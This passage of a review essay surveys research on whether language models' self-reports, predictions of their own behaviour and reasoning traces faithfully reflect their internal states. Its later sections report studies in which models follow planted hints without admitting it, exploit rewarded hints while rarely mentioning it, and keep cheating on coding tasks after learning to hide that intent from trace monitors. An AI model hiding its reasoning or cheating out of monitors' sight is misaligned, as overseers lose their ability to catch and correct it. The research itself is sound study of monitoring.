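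In an earlier version of their paper, Martorell and Bianchi found that when the software always picked the most likely digit, the ratings hardly varied, even though the probe readings changed over the conversation. The expected ratings, which average the possible digits weighted by their probabilities, did vary. Similarly, Ferrara found that Qwen2.5 7B's yes-or-no answer never changed, although its confidence in that answer did. So a signal about the model's state can affect the probabilities for the first token and then be lost when the software picks a token.

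Models can also fail to report a state when asked open questions. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected patterns for pain and other emotions and asked models about them while the injection was still active. During the pain state, Qwen2.5 32B always denied any change. Llama did so in 93.6% of its reports, and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B in 78.1%. A reader without the injection could recognize the state the models failed to report. Fear was a partial exception. At the higher dose, Qwen2.5 7B named it in 37.2% of its self-reports, compared with 7.5% of its judgments of a neutral passage.

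Repeated sampling can recover the information lost in a single-digit answer. In the first example above, the digits have a standard deviation of 0.6, so 36 answers sampled from separate copies of the conversation would give an average within about 0.1 of 6.8. A page of writing also involves many random choices, and a slight lean toward a higher rating might produce a few more cheerful phrases, but those phrases aren't independent. If the model happens to start with "I feel a quiet curiosity", it will probably write the rest of the page to match, and then choose a number that suits the page. That number might be more precise than a quick "7" but less closely related to the model's state before the question.

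Martorell and Bianchi did not test whether having a model reason before it answers would change their results, but their method could be used to test this. A researcher could have the model write nothing, a hundred tokens or a thousand tokens before giving its rating. If writing recovers the original state, ratings given after more writing should more closely follow the probe reading from before the question. If writing replaces that state, the ratings should follow only the reading taken at the end. If the model chooses a number to fit the text it has written, the rating might follow neither reading. Dadfar's runs can't distinguish these outcomes because all the activation measures were taken during the writing, with none from before it began.

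### How reports change over a conversation

A conversation can change a model's state even when nobody asks about it. Over the ten turns in Martorell and Bianchi's study, the probe readings changed significantly in 28 of the 32 combinations, and the ratings changed significantly in 26. On average, models rated themselves as happier, more interested and more focused as the conversation went on, while the probe readings for all three states fell. Impulsivity was the only state for which both rose. A welfare researcher who relied on the ratings would conclude that the models were enjoying themselves more and more, although the probe readings suggest otherwise.

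The earlier version of the paper reached much more optimistic conclusions. It used 40 conversations and mainly one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. That model's expected ratings correlated with probe readings from before the question at 0.40 to 0.76. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the correlations were 0.93 for happiness and 0.96 for interest, but close to zero for impulsivity and negative for focus. How accuracy changed over the conversation also depended on the state. For happiness in Qwen 2.5 7B, a fitted curve explained about 90% of the variation in ratings on the first turn and roughly half that by the tenth.

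The two versions differ in several ways, and it is hard to say which matters most. The new analysis adjusts for steady drift over the turns. In the earlier data, Llama's happiness ratings and probe readings both rose during the conversation, and two quantities that both rise will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. Drift can't be the whole explanation, because the close fit for Qwen on the first turn involved no drift. The new analysis also adjusts for lasting differences between conversations, so a model's score benefits less from merely rating a cheerful conversation higher than a gloomy one throughout. Such ratings could be accurate in a crude way, but they wouldn't show how the model's state had changed since the last turn.

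## Comparisons between a model and an outside observer

Even when a model's report matches a probe, an outside reader might have made the same report from the text, so researchers compare the model's reports with an outside reader's. Temperature is the clearest case because the software works in a way that lets the model infer its temperature only from its text.

### A model guesses its own temperature

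Before the software picks a token, it divides every token's score by the temperature, T. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is then

P(A) / P(B) = e^(score difference / T).

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the neutral setting, an obvious next word is 1,000 times as likely as an odd one. At 0.5 it is a million times as likely, and at 1.5 only 100 times. A vocabulary contains many thousands of odd words, so at high temperatures the software soon picks one.

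Comșa and Shanahan first asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature. It usually answered that it didn't have one, and sometimes answered about body temperature instead. They then told it that it had a temperature setting and asked whether the setting was high or low. In their examples, the model answered correctly at 0.5 but rambled at 1.5 without reaching an answer.

Finally, they had the model write a short sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was low or high. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

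Here a self-report improved because the extra sentence the model wrote gave it evidence, which is why Comșa and Shanahan asked for that sentence. They call this minimal introspection because the setting influenced the answer, though only through the sentence. They didn't measure how often such answers are right, but they note that the model was sometimes wrong.

Song and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models write a sentence and then report whether their temperature was high or low. Google had withdrawn the original Gemini models, so they used newer ones. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the real temperature, all four models nearly always reported a high one after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual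 sentence.

All four models then judged whether each sentence written at a temperature of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above, came from the low or the high group. The judges also knew what kind of sentence the writer had been asked for. Guessing would be right about half the time. The models did no better than that when they judged their own temperature just after writing, and the judges did no better either. When models judged sentences in a separate conversation, they were no more accurate on their own than on other models'.

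The low scores were partly due to the test. A judge that always answers "high" for crazy sentences and "low" for factual ones will be right about half the time on those sentences. Even with perfect answers on the rest, it would score only 67% overall. Two judges both scoring at chance is also weak evidence that they are equally good, as it was for some of the ratings by Nisbett and Wilson's observers. Here, though, the architecture already rules out the model having private access to the setting.

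A model could still have one advantage over other judges if it can recognize words it would hardly ever choose. This would depend on knowledge of its own habits, which a fresh copy of the model would share, rather than on memory of the setting. The models could have used such knowledge in the separate-conversation test, but they showed no sign of doing so.

### Models that predict their own behavior

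A model's habits are a more promising subject for self-reports, because the same weights produce both the behavior and the report. Much of the later work builds on or disputes an experiment in *Looking Inward*, in which Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B about their own answers to short questions. For example, a model might continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers quoted the question and asked what the second character of the model's response would be, so the correct answer was "o".

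Without training, the models did little or no better than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on kinds of questions absent from the training set. They also trained other models on the same facts about that model.

| Model to predict | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
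|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% right | 31.8% right (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% right | 36.6% right (Llama 3.1 70B) |

General ability can't explain this, since each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. More data wouldn't have closed the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. But for the older GPT-3.5, the advantage in self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

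The predictions also changed along with behavior. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which changed how GPT-4o answered other questions. On questions where its answer had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behavior.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and pick out the second letter, "u", in later ones, within a single pass. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't compose a story in a single pass.

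Binder and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning first because they expected basic introspection not to depend on written reasoning. They left the effect of such reasoning to later work. The ban also has a practical reason, since a model that could write first might answer the quoted question and read off the second letter.

### The reply from similar models

GPT-4o may predict Llama badly just because the two models were trained on different data and behave differently. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore looked for observers almost identical to the model being predicted. Their 21 open models included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random seed used to start training.

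The researchers gave the models pairs of slightly different sentences, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The difference in log probability between the two sentences measures how strongly a model favors one when it produces text. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether a given sentence was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favored one answer. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

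The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. The models were good at grammar whether measured by their answers or their probabilities, but the two measures agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model seems to use partly different knowledge to write a sentence and to judge one.

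This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because these models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models were also poor at it before training. But it suggests a different reading of their result. A model very similar to Llama would probably predict Llama well, since it could answer the quoted question itself and would usually get the same country. Llama's advantage in predicting itself would then come from this kind of similarity, which every model has to itself. Even so, Llama must have used something besides the training examples, or GPT-4o would have predicted Llama's answers just as accurately.

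### Self-prediction without room to write

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested newer models without special training. The four tasks were to predict a particular word in an answer, predict a choice in an ethical dilemma, identify which of several prompts had produced a text, and write clues from which a fresh copy of the model could guess a secret word. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

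A model's advantage over an outside observer may be small. The paper's results table gives an average of 64.2% for "self introspection" and scores between 55.8% and 66.9% for ten named models. The paper doesn't explain how these figures relate. If the named models' scores are for predicting one another, five of them scored higher than the average for models predicting themselves.

In the dilemma task, the researchers had a model reason in writing ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two options. They then asked it to answer without reasoning, either by choosing immediately or by predicting what it would conclude after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate choices were. The predictions may have drawn on information about its own reasoning, or only on how reflection tends to change anyone's answer to such dilemmas.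 The comparison had no outside observer, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Naphade and colleagues also forbid written reasoning before a prediction, because a model might use it to simulate itself. They accept that reasoning could improve introspection and leave the question to future work. Their results, like those of Binder and colleagues, are therefore about reports a few words or numbers long.

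For many of these tasks, we can guess what writing would do. A model that couldn't name its main character in advance could write the story and then name her. Its report would be accurate because it had already done the task, but anyone who read the story could report the same thing. Neither study tests what would happen if the model wrote a page about its habits without doing the task, and this is harder to guess. The page might help the model more than it helped a reader, or it might contain only generalities about how models behave.

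### Reporting the weights behind a decision

One can predict an answer without knowing what produced it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe how they weigh the considerations in a choice. They invented 100 shoppers, most with familiar names, such as Macbeth, who was looking for a condo. Each shopper had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the product.

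Suppose Macbeth gives size a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. A condo with a size of 0.9 and a ceiling height of 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52. One with a size of 0.6 and a ceiling height of 0.1 scores 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth chooses the first. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each shopper, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used a regression to estimate the weights the models had learned.

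In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each feature. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the learned ones.

| Model | Before any training | After training on choices | After further training on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For the last column, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. The best human result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for a similar task is about 0.80.

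The models couldn't have inferred the weights from choices in the same conversation, because it contained none. Common sense wouldn't have helped much either, since the weights were random, and the untrained models could guess little about them, as the first column shows. But the models may have learned the weights as facts about the shoppers. A model trained on many examples of Macbeth turning down high ceilings might learn "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" much as it would learn a fact about a character in a novel. It could then report that fact without using whatever drives its choices. Plunkett and colleagues concede that training on choices might have directly made the models more likely to give the right report.

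The untrained model is a poorly informed observer because it never saw the training choices. An observer who read Macbeth's 50 training choices could run a regression on them and estimate the weights without access to the model. The comparison rules out common sense as the explanation for the accurate reports, but it doesn't show that the model knows more about its preferences than a careful reader of its training data would.

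Training on reports also improved the models' descriptions of preferences they had not been trained to have, such as how they would choose cereal for Jean Valjean. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. Common sense is a serious rival explanation because these preferences presumably come from general ideas about people and cereal, which another model could use to guess them.

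### Looking for a shared cause

If a model's reports come from separately learned facts, different parts of the network may produce the report and the decision. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* tests this with the same kind of shoppers and an open model, Qwen3 32B. The researchers froze the model's original weights and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, only on choices.

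The model learned to make the intended choices well before it learned to describe them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers therefore had two versions of the model that made similar choices, but only the later version described them accurately.

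The two versions stored the preferences in different places. When the researchers removed the adapter layer by layer, the accurate version's answers changed five or six layers earlier than the other's. The researchers suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the model's existing machinery for describing things to use it. Results from a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, support this. It reported inaccurately when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

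They then trained 32 pairs of small adapters. Each pair learned a single new shopper, with one adapter on top of each version. For every adapter, they estimated how much each component contributed to the decision and, separately, to the report. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical patterns. To check that the overlap mattered, they switched on only the components most important for one task and tested the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

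This is better evidence than a correlation between reports and choices, because it links the report to what produces the choice. If the shared component holds something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" and that also drives the choice, the report still describes a real cause. The method works better for groups of models than for single models, since the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. The researchers note that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose account is true but doesn't come from the process it describes.

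The researchers ran nearly all these tests with Qwen's reasoning mode off. In one evaluation, they turned it on without retraining the model, and the sharp early drop in the accuracy of its reports did not appear. Versions that reported inaccurately when they had to answer immediately did comparatively well when they could reason first. Of the experiments in this group, this one comes closest to testing whether writing more makes a self-report more accurate.

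One explanation is that an early version of the model stored the preferences in late layers, so a report made immediately may not have been able to use them. Writing could put that information into the text, where early layers can process it. For example, the model could imagine a few choices in its trace, and then either the model or an outside reader could work out the weights from them.

Reasoning may also have changed the choices. Before training, the larger Qwen models' reports already agreed moderately with their choices, probably because both reflected common sense. If reasoning pulled an early version's choices and reports back toward common sense, they would agree again even if the model had not become better at describing its learned preferences. The evaluation covered a single training run, gave no estimate of uncertainty, and did not include an outside reader guessing the weights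 from the traces.

### Classifiers that see only the input

Singh and colleagues used simple classifiers, rather than a language model, as the outside observer when they re-examined two experiments in which models seemed to report their own activations.

In the first study, Li Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with one of two labels. The label depended on which side of a dividing line the model's own activations for that sentence fell. After seeing enough examples, the model could label new sentences fairly well, which the researchers took as a sign that it was monitoring its activations.

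Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the numbers that the model first assigns to each word, before its layers add context. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model at predicting the labels. The labels evidently followed something visible in the sentences, such as whether the action was wrong, so the model could have learned them without monitoring its own internal state.

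They also shuffled the moral labels before fitting the dividing line, so that the line had no connection with the meaning of the sentences. The new labels still came from the model's activations, but the model's accuracy in reporting them fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. This shows that the model couldn't report an arbitrary feature of its activations. It might still be able to report a meaningful feature, but those are the features an observer is most likely to guess from the input.

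In the second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave a model false information, such as that the capital of France is Rome. Labels derived from the model's activations rated how strongly each answer, Paris or Rome, registered internally on a three-level scale. The classifiers received only two words, either "France" and "Rome" or "Paris" and "Rome".

| Label to predict | Model | Classifier, "France" and "Rome" | Classifier, "Paris" and "Rome" |
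|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% | 48% |

The classifiers did at least as well as the models without any indication that anything was in conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers picked up on how common each name is, since models remember facts about common names better. This comparison was less even than the first, because the models were given 30 labeled examples and the classifiers could learn from up to 450. The result shows that someone could predict the labels without access to the model's state, but it doesn't rule out that the models had such access.

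### What makes an observer fair

A comparison is fair only if the observer sees the same text as the model. If the model has written a page before reporting, the observer needs the whole page, including any reasoning hidden from users. Otherwise, the model may do better only because it has more to read. The observer should also know what the model was asked to do. An observer who didn't know that the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence would easily mistake the sentence for the product of a high sampling temperature.

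The observer must also be skilled enough to use that text. Binder and colleagues handled this well by training the observer until more examples stopped helping. Song, Mahowald and Hu went further by using near-twins, which have almost the same abilities and habits as the model. But comparison with a near-twin is a very strict test. If a model and its twin both lean toward Ghent, the twin can correctly predict the model's lean by describing its own, even if both have excellent access to their own states. The model may therefore have such access even if it is no more accurate than its twin, though being clearly more accurate would be strong evidence of it.

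Finally, the observer shouldn't have useful information that the model lacks. An observer with extra information can match a model that has real access, and the comparison then won't reveal that access. The classifiers with 450 examples had this advantage. The model that read reasoning traces in the confidence study may have had it too, if it could answer questions that the model that wrote the traces couldn't. Some knowledge is hard to equalize; for example, two models trained on different books about Flemish painting will make different guesses from the same page.

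Even a fair comparison needs many trials to detect a small difference. Suppose a model describes its lean correctly 72% of the time after writing a page, and a good observer is right 70% of the time from the same page. If they judged separate sets of conversations, each would need about 4,000 to distinguish that two-point gap clearly from chance. They would need fewer if they judged the same conversations and tended to make the same mistakes. Song and colleagues' temperature test had at most 324 sentences from each model, so it could have missed a difference of several points.

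## Tests of reasoning traces as accounts of how an answer was reached

A reasoning trace looks like a transcript of someone thinking aloud, and people tend to read it as one. Like thinking aloud, a trace is produced during the task, so it doesn't depend on memory of the task afterwards, and it leaves out steps that happen too automatically to put into words. But a person can usually solve the same problem in silence, whereas a model that writes no trace loses its working memory. Removing the trace therefore changes much more than whether the model comments on its work.

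Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 mentally has the intermediate product 144 (24 × 6) in mind whether or not they say it, but a model may have to write "144" before its early layers can use the number in the next step. The trace helps produce the answer, and it can do this well even when it is a poor explanation of how the model got there.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which a prompt can affect an answer. The prompt can shape the trace, which then shapes the answer, or it can affect the answer directly, in which case the trace may look convincing without having contributed anything. Even when the prompt's whole influence passes through the trace, the trace can omit the source of that influence. For example, a user might remark, "I think it was Ghent," and the model might then write a paragraph about the painters' guild in Ghent that determines its answer.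 The remark affected the answer through the trace, but someone who read only the trace would not know the user had made it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning traces tended to be faithful when the model needed them to do the task well. It also cites the view that a trace is an "externalized computational state" rather than an attempt to communicate. On that view, a trace shows the steps the model worked through but may not show why it chose that method.

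People's transcripts also reveal more than models' traces when an answer is wrong. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 192,000 model traces with 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. When people got a problem wrong, their transcripts became incoherent and contained more remarks about what they did and didn't know, while the models' traces stayed highly coherent even when the answer was wrong.

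Models can also write fluent think-aloud text that doesn't match the thinking it is supposed to represent. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, had GPT-4.1 play a chemistry student and continue real students' transcripts. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model reconstructed the problem and worked through a multi-step solution. With more context, its continuations became more coherent but hardly more like what the students said next. It also overestimated their performance more, giving them an 83% chance of getting the next step right when they did so about 36% of the time. The model was imitating someone else, so this isn't a test of self-report, but it does show that fluency is weak evidence of accuracy.

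### Damaging a trace to see whether the answer changes

Researchers can test whether a model uses its trace by damaging the trace and having the model finish from there. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023, cutting traces short or inserting mistakes. According to *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, accuracy fell sharply on difficult questions, most of all when the mistake came early. On easy questions, it hardly changed even when the researchers removed the entire trace.

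So a model may depend on its trace for a hard problem, but also write one for an easy problem it could have answered without it. Amii concludes that we can't trust traces the way we trust people's words, because people who think aloud mostly say what they think. The comparison is roughly fair for people who only voice their thoughts, but much less fair for people who give reasons, such as the jam tasters, whose preferences seem to have changed because they wrote down their reasons.

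These damage tests have a flaw. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems often end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Damaging the last third of a solution also corrupts this line, and a model may simply copy the wrong answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this with a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, on 300 problems. Damaging the last third lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with an answer line, but by only 4 points when Garcia had removed the line first.

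Garcia also gave models solutions in which every step was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen about 1%, so the problem may be minor in the largest models.

These tests show how a model reads a finished solution, which may differ from how it uses a trace while writing one. When Garcia checked models during writing, they had settled on the answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. This seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, whose probes showed models often settling on an answer and then continuing to write as if they hadn't. The kind of question may explain the difference, since a model can recall a fact before it writes anything but usually has to work through the steps of a long calculation to get the result.

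Garcia recommends three controls for such a test, which are asking the question without a solution, checking where the solution states its answer, and damaging each part of the solution in turn. Without the first control, a researcher might conclude that a step was unimportant when the model never needed any of the solution.

### Hints planted in the question

Damage tests show whether a trace affected the answer, but not whether it leaves out other influences. To check for omissions, researchers add something to the prompt that could sway the answer and see whether the trace mentions it. In one early test, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

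Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned using the hint. Of those traces, 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's did.

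Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, using hints that each pointed to a wrong answer. The average rate of admission was much higher, at 69.7%, but it varied with the hint and between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2.

| What the hint appealed to | Answers it changed | Traces that admitted relying on it |
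|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expected | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to acknowledge following a hint presented as their own earlier answer. But that hint changed only about 11% of answers, and some of those changes may have had nothing to do with it. Suppose any change to the prompt makes a model switch its answer on 9% of questions, choosing each of the three other options equally often. It would then choose the hinted option by chance on 3% of questions, more than a quarter of the cases counted as influence. In those cases, a trace would be correct to leave out the hint. Chen and colleagues adjusted their rates for chance switches, but Young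 did not.

The results also depend on what counts as an admission. The main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each trace relied on the hint. A second method searched for key phrases and used other models only for unclear cases. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the first method gave an admission rate of 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but about half then seemed to reach the answer on other grounds. If the professor's opinion changed the answer, those other grounds may be a rationalization, and a reader who saw the opinion mentioned and then set aside would be more misled than one who saw no mention of it.

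For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the two judges may have applied different standards, so none of these percentages is a reliable measure of a model's honesty. But in every model, some traces left out a hint that had probably changed the answer.

### Is an omission a false account?

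*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) concludes from earlier studies of this kind that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a trace that doesn't mention the hint may just be incomplete. No trace can list everything that affected an answer, and a different trace for the same question might mention the hint.

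Researchers drew many traces for each question and counted how often at least one was faithful. When the hint came from a professor, the rate rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces for a small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for two other models. Extra traces hardly helped for hints in the metadata or in a pattern of black squares, which suggests that the models seldom mention those influences at all.

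The 90% figure offers little reassurance to someone who reads only one trace. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it about 90% of the time, but a reader with a single trace would miss the hint's influence about 87% of the time. Distinguishing incomplete traces from false ones matters for understanding the model, but it gives that reader no extra information.

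Training can also affect which influences a trace mentions. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting hints earned rewards. The models learned to exploit the hints, but their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized a model during training when its trace revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still often cheated but no longer mentioned it in the trace.

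### Longer traces are not more candid

Chen and colleagues found that traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those in which the model acknowledged using it, even though a longer trace has more room to mention the hint.

This doesn't mean that length makes a trace less faithful. A model that writes "the professor says C" can stop there, but one that doesn't cite the professor has to find another argument for C, which may take more words if C is wrong. Difficult questions might also produce both longer traces and fewer admissions. Either way, a reader who assumed the longer traces were more candid would have been wrong more often than right.

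Young found no consistent relationship across the 12 models between the length of a model's traces and how often it admitted using hints. GPT-OSS-120B had one of the shortest typical traces, at 951 tokens, and admitted using hints 84.9% of the time. OLMo-3-7B had the longest, at 3,818 tokens, and admitted it 56.9% of the time. But OLMo-3.1-32B also wrote long traces, at 3,290 tokens, and its rate was 81.0%. The models differ in many ways besides trace length, so the comparison can't show what would happen if one model wrote more. A better experiment would vary a single model's reasoning budget, as the experiments on confidence did, and measure how often it admits using hints at each budget.

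Length can also distort the measurement. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used a key word search and found the hint in the trace but not in the final answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the search found the hint in 93% of traces and in none of the 819 final answers. But the key words included "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in a few thousand tokens for unrelated reasons. The prompt also told the models to select exactly one answer, so a final answer may leave out the hint simply because it is brief. Even so, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

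### How a model says it adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports a similar gap in a case without hints. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

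The researchers traced these steps in a simplified copy of the model, so their account is also an approximation. But they found no sign that the model carried a digit, and its explanation seems to have been reconstructed afterward. Almost anyone asked how to add 36 and 59 would give the same explanation, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. A longer explanation might have described the columns and the carried digit in more detail, but that detail, though correct as arithmetic, would still have misdescribed what the model did.

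The same words might have been accurate if the model had written them before answering. If it first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", later tokens can use the carried 1, and the schoolbook method may become part of how the model reaches 95. Asking for the working in advance can make it a more accurate account by changing how the model does the sum.

### Asking about an influence before or after the answer

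*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) tested whether timing also matters when a model reports what influenced it. This small independent study gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 30 estimation problems, each containing a misleading number, or anchor. One prompt included the claim that some sources put the population of Senegal at 54 million, about three times the true figure. The models had to list anything in the prompt that could bias their estimate, either just before or just after giving it.

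The study's preregistered prediction was that the models would name the anchor more often before committing to an estimate. They named it 100% of the time before and 99.4% after, so the prediction failed. The anchor had noticeably shifted the typical estimate in only 8 of the 60 combinations of problem and model, so at first sight the models were reporting an influence that was mostly absent.

The wording of the question may be a simpler explanation. An AI reviewer of the draft pointed out that the anchor obviously could bias an estimate, so "yes" was correct whether or not it had. The models were therefore asked again, this time to name only the parts of the prompt that had actually changed the estimate. They named the anchor 8.9% of the time before the estimate and 5.0% after.

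These later reports were somewhat accurate. The models named the anchor in 10 of the 24 cases where the estimate had moved at least 15% toward it, and in 15 of the 336 cases where the estimate had not. They therefore missed more than half of the real shifts, and when they did name the anchor, they were right in 10 of 25 cases. That is far better than chance, since only 24 of the 360 estimates had shifted that much, but the reports still need to be checked.

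Even this result depends on the scoring. Reports on the reworded question were scored under a stricter rule, which counted them only if they claimed that the anchor had changed the estimate. In a sample rescored under the original, looser rule, the models no longer named the anchor more often where it had affected the estimate. In seven of the eight combinations where the anchor had an effect, the model had repeated the anchor as its estimate, perhaps because it treated the number as reliable. If so, it is debatable whether the anchor "biased" the model.

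Asking the model about bias also seems to have reduced the bias. The anchor pulled estimates about 10% toward itself on average without the question, compared with about 5% when the model gave the list first and 3.5% when it gave the estimate first. Both requests were in the same prompt, so in both cases the model had read the question about bias before it wrote anything. Russo and colleagues saw something similar in students who knew in advance that they would have to report on their thinking. This reactivity is useful for getting better estimates, but not for learning how the model normally behaves.

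### Arguments and expressions of confidence

A model may also have to choose between a document and what it learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models 200 factual questions along with a document that stated a wrong answer. Each model reasoned in writing, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered. In one version of the prompt, the user presented the document as a new source after the model had answered. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

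In 71 cases, the same model accepted the document under one instruction and rejected it under the other, but its reasoning hardly changed. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, pairs of traces that led to opposite answers scored 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that led to the same answer and 0.140 for traces on unrelated questions. For example, when asked about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same facts both times. It described him as a Japanese astronomer who was associated with a comet of 1965 and taught guitar. It then partly accepted the document in one case and rejected it in the other.

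On questions about obscure subjects, models gave slightly higher confidence ratings when they could answer correctly before seeing the document. The correlation was 0.134, so the ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in whether the models could answer. The subject's fame didn't predict the ratings on these questions, so the models weren't just rating fame. Models also tended to give lower ratings when they accepted the document. Jeripity Venkata concludes that people who monitor models should pay attention to the confidence in a trace and not to its argument.

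The first half of that advice has better support than the second. Two texts about the same astronomer will score as similar even if one ends "so he was a politician" and the other "so he wasn't". Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the traces, to keep superficial differences from affecting the score. But the model's reason for accepting or rejecting the document would appear in those phrases, so the measure may have missed the most relevant part of the argument.

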